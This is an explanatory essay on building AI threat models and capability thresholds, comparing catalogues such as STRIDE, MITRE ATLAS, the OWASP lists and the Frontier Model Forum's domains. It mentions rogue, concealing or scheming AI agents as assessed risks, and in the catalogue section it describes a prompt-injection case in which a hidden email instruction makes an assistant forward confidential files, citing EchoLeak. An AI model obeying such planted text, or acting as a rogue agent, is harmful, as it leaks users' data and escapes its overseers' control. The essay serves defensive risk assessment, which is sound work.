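# Tailoring threat models to stakeholder priorities in AI risk assessment

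## What a threat model does in a capability-based risk assessment

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, how, and with what result. AI developers use threat models to decide which of a new model's abilities to test before release, and which test results should delay or change the release. The practice comes from computer security and national security. Governments, insurers and organisations that use AI systems also have decisions to make, so the stakeholders (anyone who uses the assessment to make a decision, or who would bear the harm) can differ considerably between assessments.

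One general threat is that AI helps an unskilled attacker damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on AI that could match highly skilled people across most mental work, uses a similar threat as its example of misuse. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a version in which the attackers are software developers without cybersecurity expertise. If an assessor had only the general description of the threat when deciding whether a company may release a model, it would be unclear what she should test.

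An outside attacker must learn what systems the plant runs and then break into its network, so the assessor would want to know how much the model helps with reconnaissance and break-ins. An attacker who works at the plant is already inside. Gekker and colleagues point out that outside reconnaissance then hardly matters, and they instead treat lateral movement as critical, which means getting from one machine to another within the network while still being able to run malicious code. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. Location matters too, since an assessor in a country without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. The sentence about the unskilled attacker fits all of these cases equally well, so the assessor would be unsure what a pass or a fail on any single test showed about it.

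A threat model becomes a threat scenario when someone specifies the actor, target, method, time span and scale of harm. Gekker and colleagues, like several other writers, call this a "risk scenario". One of their threat models is that AI might enable cybersecurity experts to build weapons that only states could build before. In the matching scenario, an expert writes malware as good as Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. This scenario still doesn't specify the time span or the scale of the damage.

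### Uplift, marginal risk and the baseline

The threat actor is the person, group, state or AI system that causes the harm. AI systems are included because Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their method for setting thresholds, described below, concerns misuse.

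Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a threat actor's ability to cause harm. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to what existing tools already make possible. A new model may give a novice large uplift compared with having no AI at all, but releasing it adds little marginal risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download.

A capability-based risk assessment depends on its baseline, which is harder to choose than it looks. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks from its most capable models, the misuse thresholds refer to additional harm relative to a baseline without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that a release adds little if similar models with few safeguards are already available. *Risk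 thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had warned about a stronger version of this reasoning, in which each company also allows for the systems it expects its competitors to release. Each may then behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will. Google's rule is milder because it covers only models that are already public, but several companies applying it in turn could arguably still raise the baseline step by step.

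Koessler and colleagues also insist on stating marginal risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### From threat modelling to safeguards

Shah and colleagues set out how a developer gets from a threat to a decision, starting with threat modelling. The developer describes the likely threat actors and their motives, asks what each could do with the model that they could not do without it, and develops realistic accounts of the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage expected from each.

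The developer uses these accounts to infer capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires further assessment or safeguards. Shah and colleagues place a threshold where a threat actor with the model could do severe harm much more easily than with existing tools. They want the threshold to be relevant to a decision, so it should be the level at which the developer can no longer safely hold or release the model without further measures.

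Capability evaluations come next. They test whether the model can do tasks that a threat scenario depends on. Developers often cannot test a whole scenario, such as an amateur building a bioweapon with a chatbot's help, because doing so would be unethical or too expensive. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, such as multiple-choice questions on how to synthesise a pathogen or open questions whose answers a specialist scores. They may also let the model use software tools to attempt some of the activities that an attack would require. The most direct option is a human uplift trial, in which people try a difficult task with the AI system's help and evaluators measure how far they get. Shah and colleagues recommend such trials where other proxies reveal little about how useful the model would be to different threat actors.

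The tests also have to draw out what the model can do. A motivated attacker will try better prompts, extra tools or further training, and an evaluator who tries none of these will underestimate what the attacker could do with the model. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand in which tool use and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. They consider it an open question how much of this effort is enough.

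If the model does badly on suitable proxy tasks, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to contribute to the harm and needs no special safeguards against it. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer can no longer argue this. The developer must then train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict access to vetted users, protect the model's files against theft, or do several of these together. The original threat modelling is useful again here because which safeguards are needed, and how robust they have to be, depends on who the attacker is.

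Developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety buffer that gives them a warning before a model reaches a threshold. Google now has "early warning evaluations", which test the specific scenarios from its threat modelling, and "alert thresholds", which it designs to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Evaluation results have already led to requirements for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it required such safeguards.

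Shah and colleagues expected developers to revise their thresholds repeatedly, because society's defences change as the models do. OpenAI was doing so by August 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

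### Why developers measure capability and not risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a comparable rule might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

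In principle, a risk threshold is a better instrument than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, and a company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biological and cyber threats. Two capability thresholds set separately may permit very different amounts of risk without anybody noticing. Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, what resources and intentions they have, and how well society has prepared. The expected harm from a scenario is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. A capability evaluation mainly helps estimate the chance of success.

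The estimate is hard to produce. AI has caused too few severe incidents to calculate frequencies from, and rare, very damaging events are difficult to estimate in any field. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points. Estimators therefore rely on modelling and expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability or quantity estimates from specialists. In a Delphi study, one form of elicitation, participants answer in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) reports a Delphi study in which cybersecurity experts assessed a single scenario and gave confidence intervals around their estimates. Intervals are the honest way to report such judgements, but they are hard to compare with a fixed limit. If the experts' range begins below the limit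 and ends above it, the comparison doesn't settle whether the risk is within the limit, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to prefer the lower end. Koessler and colleagues, who recommend such limits, raise this incentive as an objection to them.

Capability is easier to evaluate. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree, once the results are in, on whether the model has exceeded a threshold, and they would much rather argue while designing the test than afterwards. For that reason they too prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Most developers' safety policies include capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose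 members include the large developers, identifies them as the most common type of threshold for cyber risks.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first define how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then make decisions mostly by those thresholds. The threat model connects the limit to the thresholds (they prefer "risk model", since a term from security may draw attention only to security risks). Judging what level of capability would push risk over the limit requires tracing how that capability could lead to harm. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may well stop an attack.

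### How much a single word can require

Shah and colleagues use a threshold for biological weapons to illustrate the work involved. A model reaches the threshold once its help with building a bioweapon "meaningfully increases" how much severe harm an amateur can do. They note that writing a test for this first requires quantifying "meaningfully" and deciding which bioweapons are in scope, among other things, and that this takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling".

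Suppose one model raises an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and another raises it from 10% to 11%. The first doubles the chance and the second increases it by only a tenth, yet the second adds a thousand times as much risk per attempt. Whether an increase is meaningful depends on the starting chance, which nobody can state without saying who the amateur is. Someone with a biology degree, a year to spare and access to a laboratory starts with a different chance of success than someone with none of these.

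The choice of proxy task depends on the same details. A bottleneck is the step in a threat scenario that most limits the threat actor's chance of success. A model's high score on multiple-choice questions about pathogens is worrying if the amateur's bottleneck is knowledge, but much less worrying if it is skill with laboratory equipment.

The number of amateurs also matters. In the cyber case, the Frontier Model Forum lists as unresolved how to treat cumulative uplift across many novice attackers compared with uplift that lets one actor carry out a single large attack. It also reports that several companies describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer still judges for itself what counts as "significant".

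### A sound test of the wrong scenario

Evaluations can fail for ordinary technical reasons. Gekker and colleagues describe a test of whether a model can discover a security flaw in code. If the same task was in the training data, the model may produce the solution from memory, in which case the evaluators learn nothing about its ability to find new flaws. A careful reviewer has a fair chance of catching this by examining the test.

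An error in the threat scenario is harder to catch because the test itself can be sound. In the infrastructure case, the company might plan for an outsider when the real danger comes from employees. Its evaluators competently test reconnaissance, the model does badly, and other evaluators replicate the result. The company then releases the model, which may greatly help with lateral movement, a capability nobody measured. A wrong scenario can also overstate the risk. Gekker and colleagues observe that working malicious code will probably do no damage in a monitored network if basic security software would detect and stop it. An assessor who forgot the monitoring would demand safeguards against a model that writes such code, for very little benefit.

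Google's procedure explicitly depends on scenarios. If a model reaches none of the capability levels in its framework, Google deems the risk acceptable, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe scenarios. That inference covers only the scenarios behind those levels. Google continues to look for further areas of risk and reviews the framework at least once a year. It also monitors models after release, though this would reveal a missing scenario only once the model was in use.

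The Frontier Model Forum's survey suggests one possible gap of this kind. Developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers, and the frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be the most capable of causing great harm. This emphasis is defensible because those groups may gain less from AI at first. But a test designed around a novice's difficulties could miss substantial help to an expert, who has different difficulties.

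Outside review of the threat models would be one protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI drew on external experts for its threat models, but only an internal group approved them and no third party validated them. Even a thorough outside check of OpenAI's test results would therefore have relied on the company's own judgment that the scenarios were sound.

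## What generic threat-model catalogues contain

An assessor can check a company's scenarios, or her own, against a threat-model catalogue, which is a general list of threats written for many users rather than for a particular decision. There are two kinds of catalogue, and an assessor can easily choose the wrong one because people call the entries in both "threat models". The first kind lists attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data, stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or planting text that the model treats as an instruction. The second covers harm to others through an AI system, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network or a misaligned model causes the harm itself.

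A bank buying a customer-service chatbot will mostly want a list of threats to the system, while a developer deciding whether to release a model will mostly want a list of ways the model could be used to harm others. A single scenario can involve both kinds of threat. A thief who copies a model's weights harms the developer, and may then remove the safeguards and use the model to attack other people. An assessor who consulted only one kind of list would miss half of that scenario.

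### Threats to the AI system

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE, the oldest of these catalogues, in the late 1990s for ordinary software. Its name is an acronym of six kinds of security failure: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data or code, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). The analyst diagrams the system's components and the data moving between them, then asks which of the six could happen at each component. STRIDE has no yearly editions and provides only these six prompts, so the analyst supplies everything else.

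Suppose an AI assistant can read its user's email and open and send the user's files. An outsider sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction to forward confidential documents, and the assistant obeys. Under STRIDE, this is both elevation of privilege, because the outsider gets to use the user's permissions, and information disclosure. But an analyst using STRIDE might not think of the threat if they assume that an email is only data. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, while an AI system takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream and may act on any text it reads.

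MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists attacks of this sort in ATLAS, a matrix modelled on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column covers a tactic, meaning an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting initial access to a system, and lists techniques for achieving it. MITRE also includes mitigations and case studies. The email attack falls under *LLM Prompt Injection*, in which an adversary crafts malicious prompts that make a large language model (LLM) act in unintended ways. This can give the adversary a foothold for the other steps of an operation. Because each technique is one move in an attack, the analyst may have to combine several to trace the path from the hidden instruction to the stolen documents.

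MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity level for each technique, based on the evidence behind its use. For example, a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. The levels help an analyst with limited time choose which techniques to consider, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to use a technique against her organisation.

ATLAS also changes quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 for version 5.1.0 in November. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. They also report that a joint project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Part of that work extended the coverage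 of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. Anyone who uses ATLAS in an assessment should record the version, since the autumn 2025 matrix lacks many later entries.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, instead ranks ten risks for software teams to deal with first. OWASP (2026) released the current list for LLM applications in August 2026, with attack scenarios and mitigations. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, with supply-chain risks and poisoned data or models further down. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes excessive agency mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy,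 all of which a developer can reduce. If the email assistant could read files but not send them, the hidden instruction would achieve much less. ATLAS mostly lists what attackers do, while many of OWASP's entries are weaknesses that the defender can fix.

OWASP has had a separate list for agents since December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates most of the list's ten entries with a real incident or exploit. The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, in which malicious content alters an agent's objectives or decision path, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The email attack also fits this entry, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a similar case, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The last entry is Rogue Agents, which covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed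 action. This entry needs no outside attacker, so a list for people who defend AI systems already includes a threat from an AI system itself.

OWASP's rankings need some caution. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the security company ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection is first on the list, but according to Infosecurity Magazine it would not make the top ten on raw incidents, while misinformation, ranked seventh, is among the most frequent. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the threat, and counting incidents can't distinguish between these explanations. Nor can an organisation infer the chance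 of an attack on its own system from the rank.

### Threats through the AI system

The broadest catalogue of harm to others is the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It sorts 24 risks into seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged how severe the risks could become, defines each risk in a sentence or two. The entry "Cyberattacks, weapon development, and mass harm" covers using AI to develop cyber weapons, develop or enhance other weapons, or cause mass harm in other ways. The overreliance entry covers people trusting or depending on AI in ways that may hurt them. Another entry covers attacks on AI systems, and most of what STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists contain would fit into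 it.

Developers of the most capable models use a much shorter list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the Forum's members, who then numbered six, and reports an emerging consensus on three domains:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, where AI could provide specialist knowledge, identify new agents or improve production. Developers worry especially about poorly resourced actors gaining abilities that only a few well-resourced ones have had.
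- Advanced cyber threats, where AI could help attackers find vulnerabilities, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) or attack critical infrastructure.
- Advanced autonomous behaviour, where AI systems act against human intentions or improve themselves faster than institutions can respond. The Forum considers this domain entirely novel, with no established way of assessing it.

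The list is short because the Forum reserves these frameworks for a particular kind of risk. The model must add marginal risk, and there must be a credible pathway to a very large harm (tens of billions of dollars, for example) that could be sudden or irreversible. A model that treats loan applicants unequally could hurt many people without meeting these criteria. The Forum notes that many developers have other policies for such risks.

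"Consensus" is also a rather strong word here. Each member's framework covers two or more of the three domains, so a company could omit one and still fit the description. The companies agree only that the domains belong in a framework. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they differ on how the harm would come about and how likely it is, and an assessor needs to know both to write a threat scenario.

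Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, provide something closer to a form that the assessor fills in. Their scheme describes each threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability that enables it. If the threat source is a novice using a public chatbot that can write exploits, the developer might deal with the threat by training the model to refuse. If the source is the same model, running inside a company with internet access, refusing users' requests will not help much. An entry that named only the capability would combine these two threats.

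Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory used the three fields to identify red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If it crosses a red line, development or release should stop until the risk is lower.

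No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The cyber result was soon outdated, since Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold about fourteen months later. On biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it concluded that going further would require detailed threat modelling. Evaluators could use the scheme to find the right area to examine, but not to reach a verdict. The lab assigned no zone for collusion because that risk does not follow from a single model's capability.

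Some AI risks have no threat source. For example, data centres that run on fossil fuels could worsen climate change without anyone intending it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) therefore avoids the term "threat modelling", which implies a threat actor, and proposes two ways of describing catastrophic risks that also work without one.

Chin first classifies a risk along seven dimensions:

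- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether humans, AI or both are responsible
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the harm follows a direct causal chain or comes from feedback and cascades
- reach: whether it spreads to people outside the activity
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one

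Chin lists countermeasures for many of the possible answers, such as customer identity checks where the harm is intentional. An assessor can therefore classify a risk that is not on any existing list and get some idea of what to do about it.

The classifications are open to dispute, though. Chin gives cyber offence and CBRN attacks an "internalized" reach, meaning they mainly affect those directly involved in the activity. But an attack on the power grid could also harm hospital patients who had no part in it. Chin rates the competency of gradual loss of control, in which society slowly comes to depend on AI, as "variable" in the discussion but "competent" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and these cases suggest that two assessors could easily classify the same risk differently.

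The other half of the proposal traces a causal pathway from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. In gradual loss of control, AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy as a result.

Setting out the steps makes it easier to see where someone could intervene. For example, a developer can restrict a biological design tool before anyone misuses it. Chin thinks early intervention is difficult for gradual loss of control because people mostly want the capability, so remedies have to come later, in how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces. Chin draws one illustrative pathway for each of six risks and does not estimate the probability or severity of any.

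### How much of a threat each format describes

No single threat fits all eight formats, so the table below uses the email attack for the catalogues of threats to an AI system and an AI-assisted cyberattack for the catalogues of threats carried out through one. "Capability" means what the AI system must be able to do.

| Format and entry | Actor | Route | Capability | Harm | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
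| STRIDE: elevation of privilege | Blank | Through a component that the analyst chooses | Blank | Someone gains permissions they shouldn't have | Whose loss, where, by when, how likely |
| ATLAS, from MITRE: LLM Prompt Injection | An adversary | Malicious prompts | Blank | Model acts in unintended ways, adversary gains a foothold | Whose loss, where, by when, how likely (maturity level only) |
| LLM list, from OWASP: prompt injection | A legitimate user or a malicious actor | Input that changes the model's behaviour | Blank | Harmful content, disclosure of sensitive information | Whose loss, where, by when, how likely (rank only) |
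| Agent list, from Sotiropoulos and colleagues: Agent Goal Hijack | Blank | Malicious content that changes the agent's objectives | Acting as an agent | Unintended actions | Whose loss, where, by when, how likely |
| MIT: cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm | Malicious actors | Developing cyber weapons | Blank | Mass harm | Whose loss, where, by when, how likely |
| Frontier Model Forum: advanced cyber threats | Threat actors | Finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, attacking infrastructure | Enabling novel attacks or greatly reducing the expertise needed | Disruption of essential services | Whose loss, where, by when, how likely |
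| Shanghai AI Lab: cyber offence | Assessor names the threat source | Assessor writes the scenario | Getting from a vulnerability to a working exploit unaided | Assessor names the unacceptable outcome | Whose loss, by when, how likely (the environment partly covers where) |
| Chin: cyber offence | Human or AI, acting intentionally | Someone uses a capable model in an attack | Offensive cyber ability | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, international conflict | Whose loss (a hint under "reach"), where, by when, how likely |

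Even the filled cells give little detail. "An adversary" could be a teenager or an intelligence service. The capability column is fullest in the lower rows, where the formats come from work on what models can do. A developer could begin designing a capability evaluation from the Forum's entry or the Shanghai laboratory's, but not from MIT's.

The people who write a catalogue can't know most of what belongs in the last column. Microsoft points out that a behaviour which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. At a firm whose staff use the same system a thousand times a day, it would occur about once every three years. A general catalogue can't give a single figure that is right for both.

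### What a shared list adds and what it can hide

The most obvious benefit is coverage. Suppose a doctor accepts a wrong dose from an AI system that nobody has attacked. STRIDE has no category for this, because there was no spoofing, tampering or other security failure. Microsoft includes overreliance among the risks that traditional threat models often overlook. MIT's list has an entry for it, so an assessor who reads the 24 definitions will at least have to decide whether it applies to her case.

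A shared catalogue also gives teams a common vocabulary. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling because, in the consultancy's experience, teams without such a vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is a practitioner's impression, not the result of a controlled comparison. Teams could also treat ATLAS itself as a checklist.

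Common terms also make assessments easier to compare. OWASP now maps its LLM list to ATLAS, to guidance from the American standards institute NIST, and to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. If two companies report that they tested for prompt injection, a reader knows roughly what they mean, though the tests may have been different. One company might have tried a single malicious email, and the other a long operation against an agent with access to its files.

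The main danger is that a finished list looks complete. A team that has dealt with all ten risks may well feel that it is done, although there is no reason why LLM applications should have exactly ten serious risks. People downloaded the 2026 list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, so if it omits something important, many organisations may overlook it at the same time. The incident records help only partly, because more than a thousand were too sparse to classify and they cannot cover threats that have never materialised.

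Persuasion is a plausible example of an inherited blind spot, since it does not appear in the Forum's three domains. The Shanghai laboratory included it and placed most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks, as Chin notes. The Forum's list would not have prompted a developer who treated it as complete to test for persuasion. However, the Forum expects its list to change and does not present it as exhaustive. The omission could also be deliberate, if developers doubt that persuasion could cause sudden harm on the scale their frameworks require, but a reader can't tell that from the list alone.

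Microsoft recommends starting with what needs protection rather than with attacks, and it includes users' safety and their trust in the system among the things to protect. An assessor who lists these things before opening a catalogue can compare the two, and is less likely to accept the catalogue's scope without question.

Agreement between catalogues is weaker evidence than it seems, because they borrow from each other. The Forum compiled its domains from its members' frameworks. Chin then chose CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because leading developers typically test for them, and cites the Forum's report for this. Both works contain much the same three risks, but both draw on the same few companies, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Evidence with a different origin is a better check. OWASP's incident records have many gaps, but they did not come from the practitioners'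 vote, so they could cast doubt on the practitioners' first choice.

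## Turning a general threat into one that fits a decision

Most threat catalogues don't specify whose loss matters, where, or by when, because the answers depend on a decision their writers know nothing about. Gekker and colleagues, who design evaluations at Pattern Labs, describe a procedure for supplying these details. The assessor identifies the decision and who makes it, selects threat models and scenarios, works out which AI capabilities are critical to them, and sets the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

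In Gekker and colleagues' running example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The worry is that the system could enable software developers without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The procedure comes from practice, and they leave empirical tests of it to future work, so for now readers have to judge it by its reasoning.

### Naming the decision

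The assessor begins with a general worry and a decision-maker who has to act on it. A developer may want to know whether a model is safe enough to deploy, while a policymaker may want to know whether it needs stricter access controls. In the running example, Gekker and colleagues ask whether the decision-maker will rely on the evaluation alone, and whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will give a verdict. They assume that experts will analyse the results and then decide, and that the decision-maker cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction, such as the state in which it operates.

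By the end of this step, the assessor should be able to write down who decides what, with whose help, for what period and for what area. Even the scoring depends on these answers. If a model carries out 90% of an attack correctly but fails at the end, it gets zero on an all-or-nothing score. That may be right if the concern is a model that attacks on its own, but it would be badly wrong if a human attacker could finish the attack. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark Gekker and colleagues cite, score models both on completing the whole task and on their average success across its parts. Experts can consider both scores together, but for an automatic system, someone must choose one or combine them in advance.

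The step fails when the limits don't match the decision. One year is a sensible period for a company that runs the model on its own servers, since it can withdraw the model later. Shah and colleagues offer some support for a short period, because they think developers can set thresholds for current and near-future models but will struggle to anticipate suitable safeguards for capabilities far beyond today's. But if "deployment" means publishing the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies after the year ends. An assessor who looked only twelve months ahead would then leave out most of the period that the decision-maker needs to consider.

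### Choosing the scenarios

The assessor next takes the available threat models, from a catalogue or from her own team, and discards those irrelevant to the decision. The limits on time and place rule out some of them. Gekker and colleagues then ask the remaining questions, which are whether the developers know the infrastructure they might attack, whether they work there or could be anyone, and which sectors matter. They assume that the decision-maker is interested in every type of critical infrastructure but only in insiders, meaning software developers who work for the operators.

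This leaves a much narrower scenario, in which a developer at a power company or waterworks in the state uses the AI system to attack her employer's network within the next year. The assessor would still have to specify how much damage the attack would do.

The limit on jurisdiction applies to the infrastructure that the decision-maker wants to protect, but it is easy to misapply it to attackers, who could be anywhere. The mistake hardly matters for insiders, most of whom presumably live near their work. But if the decision-maker later added outsiders, an assessor who had read "one jurisdiction" as covering attackers too would exclude everyone abroad.

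Gekker and colleagues accept that an assessor often can't define every threat model beforehand, and they recommend refining an initial set while building the tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios, because a complete risk model is extremely difficult to develop. The advice is sensible, but an initial set can easily become permanent once a team has paid for tests that fit it. Suppose the assessor learns that outside contractors have wide access to the state's power stations. Like employees, they start inside the network, but they may know much less about the plant. The assessor would have to check whether the tests still fit, and she might well be reluctant to do so.

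### Finding the critical capabilities

Once the assessor has a scenario, she can ask what the threat actor needs and doesn't yet have. Gekker and colleagues advise her to concentrate on measurable capabilities that would make a critical difference to the actor's ability to cause harm. These are typically of three kinds:

- capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the threat actor
- capabilities that deal with the hardest part of the work
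- capabilities that allow the threat actor to operate on a much larger scale

The paper doesn't give separate examples of bottlenecks and hardest parts, and the two overlap. They differ when an attacker can get around the hard part. Writing code that exploits an unknown flaw may be the most difficult task in an attack, but it isn't the bottleneck for a criminal who can buy the code. A fairly easy task can be the bottleneck for someone who has never done it and has nobody to ask. One of the paper's scenarios illustrates scale. A talented developer uses language models to write advanced ransomware quickly, then sells it to several criminals. She could perhaps have written it without the models, but now many more attacks may follow.

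In the running example, the assessor mostly rules things out. General programming and basic knowledge of the plant aren't critical because the insiders already have both, and they hardly need external reconnaissance. The insiders mainly lack skill in carrying out cyberattacks. From the skills involved, Gekker and colleagues choose lateral movement. They don't assign it to one of the three kinds, but it looks most like a bottleneck, because a developer may have a legitimate login for one machine and want to damage another.

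An assessor can go wrong by defining a capability too broadly. Vulnerability research, the search for security flaws in software, could count as one capability or as a separate capability for each type of flaw. If she treats it as one capability and tests for only one type of flaw, she may miss a model that is good at finding other types. Another mistake is to choose a test because its name sounds relevant. Several evaluators have used challenges from CSAW, a hacking competition, to measure models' cyber abilities. Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these challenges test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze, and a high score on them is poor evidence that a model could help an attacker.

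An assessor can also cross too many capabilities off the list. The insider can already program, but if the AI system reduces a year of programming to a week, more insiders might attempt the attack. The threat would then grow in scale, even though no individual insider had learned to do anything new. Before removing a capability the attacker already has, the assessor should therefore ask whether the AI system would greatly reduce the time or effort needed to use it.

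### Setting the threshold

To turn a critical capability into a capability threshold, the assessor needs something to compare it with. She can start from a limit on acceptable risk or from what threat actors can already do. The threshold might be a test score, the number of flaws a model finds from a given list, or a description such as "high-school level". Gekker and colleagues set three requirements:

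- It should be reasonably convenient to measure. If it is a description, an expert at least should be able to tell what it means.
- It should correspond closely to the threat. The assessor needs a reason to think that a model at this level makes the harm more likely.
- It should be easy to resolve. Experts who examine the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it.

In the running example, a model reaches the threshold if, 10% of the time, it can generate code that moves laterally through a network and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. Evaluators can test the code against security products that meet the state's standard for critical infrastructure and that operators use now or will install within a year. The earlier choice of state determines which standard applies, the one-year period determines which products to include, and the restriction to insiders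 means the code starts inside the network.

Evaluators can measure this threshold fairly easily if they can build a realistic network. Testing against real products ties the threshold to the threat in one respect, because it excludes code that an operator's defences would easily stop. But the 10% figure is a working assumption that Gekker and colleagues don't argue for. An insider who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If her first failure got her caught, her chance would stay at 10%. The right figure therefore depends partly on how quickly operators notice a failed attempt.

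It can also be hard to tell whether the model has reached the threshold. Suppose it succeeds in 2 of 20 runs. That is exactly 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to about 32%. Two experts could disagree about the result unless they had already agreed on the number of runs and how to treat the uncertainty. Gekker and colleagues consider the number of runs a matter for the wider risk assessment, not the design of a single evaluation, so someone has to settle it there.

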